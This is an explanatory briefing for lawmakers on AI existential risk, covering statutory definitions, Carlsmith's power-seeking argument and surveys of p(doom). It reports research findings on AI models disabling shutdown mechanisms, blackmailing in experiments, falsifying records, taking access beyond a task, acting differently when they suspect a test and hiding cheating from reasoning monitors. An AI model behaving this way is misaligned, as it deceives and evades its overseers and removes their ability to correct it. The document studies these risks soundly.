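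Whether this case is existential depends on whether change is impossible or only difficult. Many people have lived under monarchs they could not vote out, but their descendants eventually replaced those monarchs. The remedy depends on who is in charge. If a few people give the orders, the case is a tyranny and the remedy is to divide their power. If no person is really in charge, the government would need to bring people back into decisions it had automated.

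In the last case, an elected government hands most of its decisions to an AI system, with the voters' consent. In her testimony, Vallor cited a fictional version, Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which Americans have given up their votes to a computer that even its designers don't fully understand.

Whether delegation is a loss of control depends on whether the next government could take the decisions back. Legislatures let independent central banks set interest rates, for example, and can change the law if they regret it. But a legal right to take decisions back would be of little use if the ministries had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, and Kulveit's point about skills suggests that this could happen without anybody intending it. The voters' consent matters, but it doesn't settle the question for later voters who want to reverse the decision and can't.

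### What the law counts

Congress has defined some of these terms. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as it appears in the U.S. Code, defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A permanent tyranny is therefore an existential catastrophe for Ord but not an existential risk under the Act, so a senator and a philosopher could misunderstand each other at a hearing.

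The Act defines "global catastrophic risk" more broadly, as the risk of events or incidents serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". (The bill summary reproduced in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) used the wording "harm, set back, or destroy".) The Act sets no threshold of deaths or dollars. Its definitions don't name AI, but its examples include accidental and intentional threats from emerging technologies.

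A loose definition does little harm because the Act mainly requires the government to assess risks. The Department of Homeland Security must report to Congress every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences.

State laws need sharper lines because they impose duties on companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of these results:

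- the death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people"
- "more than one billion dollars" in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from "a single incident", and the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

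New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds and list. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) provides the current wording, replacing the version that lawmakers first passed. The governor signed the changes on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

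Both states had considered a higher threshold. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states* reports the same figure for New York's original bill.

Fifty deaths would be a terrible accident, but civilisation has survived much worse. The low number is sensible all the same, because any single incident large enough to threaten civilisation would pass it easily. The gaps come from the other conditions:

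- Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident, and may cause no deaths or property damage that anyone could count.
- Accumulating harms can stay below the threshold. Thirty separate accidents that each killed 40 people would leave 1,200 dead without any of them passing the threshold for deaths.
- A tyranny might fall outside both laws because they exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", and a tyrant who controls the legislature decides what is lawful.
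- An economic crash may not count. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property.

The engineered pandemic would probably qualify if the model gave the terrorists expert-level help. It might not if they could have found much the same information in a public source.

Both laws partly cover loss of control. They require companies to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule excludes deception during a test designed to produce it, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers July's events at OpenAI, where the agents falsified some records during a test of their hacking ability. If a model escapes control without deceiving anyone, the laws' separate category for loss of control applies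 only when someone is injured or killed.

California has no routine way to fill these gaps. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, state officials must consider every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers that the law covers. They don't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The federal definition has no number to update, but it too refers to "events or incidents", a phrase that fits a pandemic much better than a slow loss of influence.

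### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics want committees to spend less time on all these outcomes. They argue that dramatic predictions draw limited attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. Vallor accused companies of encouraging this, and the House of Lords committee worried in 2024 that ministers would neglect more immediate problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in a study published in 2025. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. All groups remained more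 concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of danger at once. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a survey participant can add a new worry without dropping another, while a member of Congress with five minutes for questions has to choose what to ask. Funding is also limited, and the experiments did not measure how governments or donors spend their money.

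The record in Congress gives the critics only limited support. After Blumenthal mentioned extinction in 2023 and Hammond mentioned loss of control in 2025, the questioning soon moved to more familiar concerns, elections and hacking respectively. California's legislators have dealt with both familiar and unfamiliar dangers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and privacy. But the state already had a law requiring developers to publish information about their training data.

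Kasirzadeh questions the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. She cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". If smaller harms can build up to a collapse, as Kasirzadeh argues, then work on disinformation or surveillance also reduces the risk of catastrophe. But this does not apply to every present harm. A biased lending system is unjust whether or not it contributes to a collapse, and a committee can act on it for that reason alone.

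### Questions for witnesses

*Ten years after the outcome you fear, how many people are alive, who makes the important decisions, and could people still reverse what happened?*

An informative answer would identify one outcome and explain why civilisation could or could not recover from it. A witness who fears several outcomes should describe each one and give any probabilities separately. A witness who replies that AI poses "an existential risk" only repeats the term the member is trying to clarify.

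*Would this happen in one event or build up over years, and what could we measure before it was too late?*

Someone who expects a single event should name a capability or behaviour that would come before it, and someone who expects a gradual process should name a trend and the level at which it would be alarming. The trend could be the share of national income that goes to workers, or the number of public services that could no longer run without AI.

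*California and New York count more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. Would the outcome you fear meet that definition, and if not, which words would you change?*

A useful answer would say which condition the outcome fails to meet and propose wording that a regulator could apply. A witness who cannot propose such wording may still be right about the danger, but the committee would know it needs more research before it can draft a rule.

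## The argument that AI could take control from people

A witness who tells a committee that people could lose control of AI is relying on a chain of claims, and members can question each one separately. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the chain as six premises. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability so that critics could say exactly where they disagreed.

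His argument covers AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have. It does not cover rulers who use obedient AI, or the slower ways people could lose influence.

### Six premises and one multiplication

The argument is about AI agents that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These agents also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. The table lists them as "capable planning agents".

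| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Estimate in 2021 | Chance that this premise and all those above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable planning agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
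| Some agents in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each estimate assumes that the premises above it are true, so the estimates can be multiplied: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

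Changing one premise can change the result substantially. If the estimate for the difficulty of alignment rises from 40% to 80%, the result doubles to about 10%. If the chance that the damage grows into disempowerment falls from 40% to 5%, the result drops to 0.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures throughout, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

A committee meeting now might decide that capable planning agents are certain to become feasible and that companies have every reason to build them. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a probability of 9.9%. But the other premises might change too, because researchers will have had much less time to learn how to align these agents if they arrive in 2028 rather than 2060.

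People can also reach similar totals for different reasons. The AI researcher Rohin Shah got 3% using his own numbers, according to the Alignment Newsletter. A panel of experienced forecasters who reviewed the report in 2023 estimated 1%. They thought alignment was probably hard, and they were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment, feasibility and incentives. But they gave only a 5% chance that the damage would grow into disempowerment. A member of Congress who asked only for their total would not learn these reasons.

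Multiplying the probabilities of the premises can understate the risk. People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. A catastrophe could also happen without every premise being true, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for this. Nate Soares, who thinks disaster is close to certain, objects that the format treats safety as the default, and would instead ask how many things have to go right to avoid disaster.

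Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. This figure has no 2070 deadline and covers more than the six premises, so it is not a direct update of the 5%. He published the essay as he left for Anthropic, where he planned to accept shares. A committee could ask him which premises he has changed his mind about.

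### Can anyone build these agents, and would they?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and in his view this does not give them a reliable model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. If he is right, making today's systems bigger will not produce the agents in Carlsmith's argument.

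However, the premise allows any method and any date before 2070, and LeCun works on other designs that are meant to plan, so his objection is mostly about timing. His narrower claim, that systems based on language models plan badly, is also harder to defend now that, as Painter told the Senate, agents complete tasks that take human experts days. LeCun also worries less about a takeover because he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State.

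Many versions of the argument add that AI will improve itself faster and faster. David Thorstad disputed this in a 2025 article, "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. For example, doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Faster thinking may also help little if researchers still have to wait for experiments or new chips.

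Carlsmith's premises do not require an explosion of this kind. But speed affects how much time people have to notice and fix a problem, so Thorstad's objection, if correct, makes it less likely that the damage grows into disempowerment.

Evidence on automated AI research is directly relevant to this argument. Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI systems write almost all the code at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, so an outside reviewer should check them.

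Programming is only part of research. *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that counting code overstates how close companies are to removing people from research, because somebody still has to recognise a bad result.

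Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the incentives premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that useful inventions spread slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital or power company has to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and win its staff's trust before it relies on a new system. They therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

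This is a good objection to forecasts that agents will soon run hospitals. It is weaker against forecasts of automated AI research, because a company that builds an agent can start using it the same day. Carlsmith's own doubt was that companies might do most tasks with collections of specialised tools that don't plan. That doubt has less force than in 2021, because companies now sell general-purpose agents.

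### Intelligence, goals and power

The next two premises draw on a pair of claims that Nick Bostrom set out in 2012.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of a system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty.

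The thesis is about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith credits David Chalmers with the point that intelligence and particular goals could still be correlated in practice. Developers also choose their training methods to encourage good behaviour. The thesis is therefore a good answer to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be kind, but it gives no reason to expect a cruel one.

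Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. For example, a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that most of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

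Together, the two claims explain how a system could become dangerous without hating anyone. If training leaves it with a goal its developers did not intend, and people might keep it from achieving that goal, it has a reason to stop them.

### Is alignment hard?

An AI system can end up with the wrong goal in at least two ways. Its developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Or the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

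Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts these examples but thinks they prove little about catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument only works if systems are so badly misaligned that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their goals. Most of the failures he discusses come from very simple systems that could not have understood what their designers wanted.

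Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in a 2023 article that language agents, which use a language model to plan, reduce the risk of catastrophe because people can give them goals in ordinary words and read their plans. Thorstad tried a well-known example on the model GPT-4o. He told it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

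His test shows the model understood the instruction, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task, because describing good behaviour is easier than behaving well. According to Kokotajlo, the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew their actions were outside the task and went ahead anyway. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, says no developer has an adequate plan for aligning superintelligence. The best plan he knows of depends on getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem.

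#### Models that recognise tests

Others had worried about models that recognise tests before Kokotajlo did. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), one precondition for the danger was that some systems would detect whether they were in training or in use. Researchers have since begun to measure this ability.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that models were recognising tests more often and that this made testing before release harder.

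Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Anthropic examined this in the blackmail experiment that Jack Clark described to the House. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it thought it was being tested. The model's stated belief may not have caused the difference, since something else in a run could have influenced both the belief and the behaviour.

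Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to follow rules against deception, and the share of test runs in which one model, o3, took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They then altered statements about being tested in the models' reasoning. Models acted covertly less often when they were aware of a test and more often when they were unaware of it, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test. The training probably helped, but a committee could not rely on 0.4% as the rate to expect in real use.

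#### Reasoning that is harder to follow

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case also depends on people being able to read an agent's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tested whether the reasoning that models write out is honest. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most of these cases, then, a person reading the reasoning would not have learned why the model chose its answer.

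Other results are more encouraging. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected far more cheating on programming tasks than one with access only to its actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that training at the scale then in use had not made monitoring much harder.

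These findings are more mixed than Kokotajlo and Marius Hobbhahn's warnings to the Senate about AI reasoning becoming harder to read. Companies could settle much of the question by running the same monitoring tests on every new model, including those they use only internally, and publishing the results.

### Would misaligned agents seek power?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would avoid being shut down. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that leads to three other final states. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the rankings, so three quarters of possible agents would avoid it. The theorem is more general, but it uses the same kind of counting to show that an option leading to more possible outcomes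 is best for more possible goals.

Thorstad objects that counting possible goals is weak evidence of which goals a real agent will have. In one thought experiment, he replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent might count sheep forever. If there are 97 such states alongside the three in the room, the same counting method implies that 97% of possible agents would choose the sheep. He suggests that nobody believes this, so the counting should not frighten anyone either. He adds that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

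He also separates three claims that people tend to merge: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will actually pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that defenders of the argument for catastrophe mostly support the first claim, although the argument depends on the third.

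Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He models agents that choose whatever best promotes their goals, and an observer who knows nothing about those goals. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that the observer often cannot tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, money may be worth more to one agent and good allies to another. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wants.

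Tarsney's result helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Instrumental convergence is of little use for predicting the behaviour of today's agents, which have no prospect of absolute power, but more useful for predicting that of a superintelligence that might gain it. Thorstad can still reply that a superintelligence that cared about people would use its power well or decline it. Both arguments therefore depend on how well developers can align a superintelligence, which Tarsney considers an open question.

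Experiments have found behaviour that resembles a small part of the prediction. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a set of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere. In some versions of the experiment, they did so in up to 97% of runs.

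The results changed a lot with the wording of the instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority, and found that the models allowed the shutdown once the instructions made this clear. This explanation is reasonable, and it makes the experiment poor evidence of a general drive to survive. But people often give unclear instructions in real use, so the same confusion could arise there.

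The Hugging Face break-in also fits the premise in a limited way. Access to other people's computers is a kind of power, though the agents apparently wanted it for a better test score. The damage was far less than a trillion dollars, an amount Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

### From damage to disempowerment

Even very harmful agents might fail to take over. Carlsmith expects people to respond to serious incidents by recalling products, passing laws and changing how they build AI. He points out that nuclear accidents led several countries to use less nuclear power, and that people have mostly refrained from cloning humans. He therefore gave this premise a probability of only 40%, even after assuming that the agents had caused a trillion dollars of damage.

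Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips depends on somebody giving it enormous power before it had shown that it could interpret ordinary instructions sensibly. Organisations already control powerful and unreliable machines by restricting access, monitoring use and installing automatic cut-offs. They can also use AI to defend against other AI.

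A careful organisation would do this, but the July incident shows that a leading AI company did not always do so. Its agents took access that nobody had given them. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security would have stopped the agents, and that companies learn from such failures. Carlsmith is concerned that companies might not learn fast enough. Safer methods may cost more, which would give the least careful developer an advantage. Misaligned agents might also behave well for a long time after release, until they had a good chance of taking control.

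The disagreement is partly about how much warning people will get. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach has time to work if failures grow gradually and remain visible. But if AI systems speed up research while getting better at hiding what they do, people will learn less from each failure before the next one happens.

Not everyone agrees that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. Someone might think the machines would be wiser than people, or would have good lives of their own. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but that people should choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them. This is a strong reply for a democratic legislature, because a committee with no view about the distant future could still object to losing the power to decide.

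### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares think Carlsmith is far too optimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Aaron Scher, who works with them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TVW that it "would go catastrophically wrong".

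Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well. They do not write its goals line by line, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They expect training to produce goals just as far from what developers had in mind. They argue that a superintelligence would then use the world's resources for those goals, and people would die because they were in the way.

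They also think humanity gets only one attempt at aligning an AI that could take control. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but the first system capable of taking control would face conditions that no earlier test had reproduced. If its alignment failed, nobody would be able to correct it.

Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a 90% probability would reach only 53% for the conclusion. Reaching 94% would require about 99% for each premise. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this way of dividing up the problem, and their claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so they do not need a probability for the first two premises. They still need to be almost certain that alignment will fail, that the system will want what people have, and that it will succeed in taking it.

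Their best point is that success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and the evidence on test awareness supports it. The comparison with evolution is a less convincing basis for near-certainty, because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can inspect a model, change its training and try again. Carlsmith similarly objects to the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Analogies can show that a disaster is possible, but not whether its probability is 30% or 99%.

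In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei complains that some of the "least sensible voices" on AI risk became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and criticising people's tone does not refute their arguments. But his demand for evidence is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that disaster is almost impossible.

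### What technical witnesses could settle

Engineers and scientists could answer some of these questions with measurements, while others would remain open even if a committee had every company's records.

| Subject | What a technical witness could measure | What would remain a matter of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | How long agents can work without help, and how much research they complete | Whether progress will continue until they outperform the best humans |
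| Incentives | How much money and access companies already give to agents | Whether competition would outweigh caution in a crisis |
| Alignment | How behaviour changes when a model does not suspect a test | Whether methods that work on current models will work on much more capable ones |
| Power-seeking | How often agents take access they do not need, or resist shutdown | Whether this comes from confusion, bad training or a general tendency |
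| Disempowerment | How quickly a company detects and stops a misbehaving agent | Whether people could do the same against an opponent that plans better than they do |
| Catastrophe | Very little | Whether the loss of human control would be bad in itself, and how bad |

Philosophers can help most with the right-hand column.

### Questions for witnesses

*For a technical witness: when your most capable model does not suspect a test, how much more often does it break its instructions, and who outside your company has checked?*

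An informative answer would include the rate for each condition, the number of runs, the method used to make the model less likely to detect that it is being tested, and whether the figures cover models the company uses internally. A witness who gives only an overall score on alignment tests has not answered the question, because the score may reflect how well the model detects tests.

*For a technical witness: which parts of your AI research could your systems carry on for a month without human direction, and how would you discover that they had gone wrong?*

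The witness should distinguish writing code from choosing research questions and judging results, and give a recent example of an error that a person caught. If the company relies on other AI systems to find errors, the witness should say how often people check those systems' work.

*For a philosopher: power is useful for many goals, but what else must be true before an AI system would disempower humanity to get it?*

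Someone who fears a takeover should state the premise the argument is missing, such as that an AI system would care too little about people or have a realistic chance of absolute power, and give the evidence for it. A sceptic should say what behaviour, in which kind of system, would count against the view that capable AI will learn to care enough about people.

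## What a stated probability of extinction tells a committee

Carlsmith reached his 5% by multiplying six estimates that anyone can inspect. Most people who state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, give only the final number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A member of Congress who hears such a figure has to work out what kind of claim it is.

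### A degree of belief

A witness who puts the probability of extinction at 10% is reporting a degree of belief. The witness is about as confident that extinction will happen as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer who says that 10% of young drivers will crash this year can base the figure on crashes in earlier years, but there is no record of other civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate how many survived.

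An expert can sincerely give a probability of extinction that is inaccurate. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, while people outside hear it as they would hear a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Stuart Russell compared the race to superintelligence to Russian roulette in an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The comparison conveys the stakes but not the uncertainty, because the odds in Russian roulette are known.

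Members can still check a witness's estimates for consistency, and a witness who gives inconsistent ones has not thought them through. For example, the chance of extinction by 2036 cannot be higher than the chance by 2100, and extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or permanent loss of power".

### Similar numbers for different events

Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The Indian Express quoted both men's posts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the two extremes.

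| Who | Event | Period or condition | Figure | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% | The Indian Express |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
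| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None given | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None given | 99% | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |
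| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None given | Effectively zero | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |

Only Hinton and Hubinger clearly describe the same event over the same period. Their agreement may mean little, since Hinton spoke in the week that Hubinger's figure was in the news and seemed to be judging that figure. "More than 10%" could also mean 11% or 60%. Amodei's figure could include a permanent tyranny or a war that billions of people survive. Williams assumed that governments and companies would do nothing, so his 70% is not a forecast of what will happen if a law the committee is considering passes.

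Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, gave no probability. He saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In the headline, this became support for an extinction warning, but Christiano said only that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence.

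The time frame can also change when a warning is reported. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), summarised Hubinger's warning as a chance of more than 10% "this decade", but the ten-year period he gave ends about six years after the decade does. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger also stressed that the figure was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that the risk from today's models was low.

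### Does the median researcher say 10%?

Scher, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, told TVW that the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts gave a roughly 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep building it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run this survey since 2016. It published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024.

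AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

Scher therefore gave the correct number but misdescribed the event it referred to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 wording of the question, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher could have answered 90% while expecting everyone to live comfortably under machines they could never remove from power. The question also gave no deadline.

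The claim fits the previous round less well. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. A separate survey in 2019 found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). A witness could accurately say that in December 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance to extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power.

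Knowing how to build AI does not make these researchers experts on extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents employees of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it was drawn from.

### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asks about a more precise event, AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The panel started in 2025 with roughly 340 experts and 60 superforecasters. Its median forecasts from spring 2026 appear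 in a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar question in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, described in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament began with 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 superforecasters, who tried to persuade one another. The 2022 question counted only deaths within a five-year period.

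| Median forecast that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

In 2022, the median forecast of outright extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may not have been typical of their field.

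The experts' figure for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, but this is poor evidence that concern has faded, because the 2026 panel had different members from a wider range of backgrounds. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is still only one in a thousand, but that is ten times the 2022 figure, even though half the time to 2030 has already passed.

AI Impacts' 10% can be higher than these results, even though killing a tenth of humanity should be easier than killing everyone, because AI Impacts also counted disempowerment without deaths and set no end date. A lower threshold for harm can also raise the figures sharply. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which counted a financial loss of $100 billion as "catastrophic", 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

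### Mean and median

Suppose five witnesses give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 20%. Both figures are accurate, so a senator who wants a strict law can say that the panel's average estimate is one in five, while a colleague who opposes it can say that the typical witness thinks one in twenty. If the most worried witness lowered their estimate from 80% to 30%, the mean would halve to 10% and the median would stay the same.

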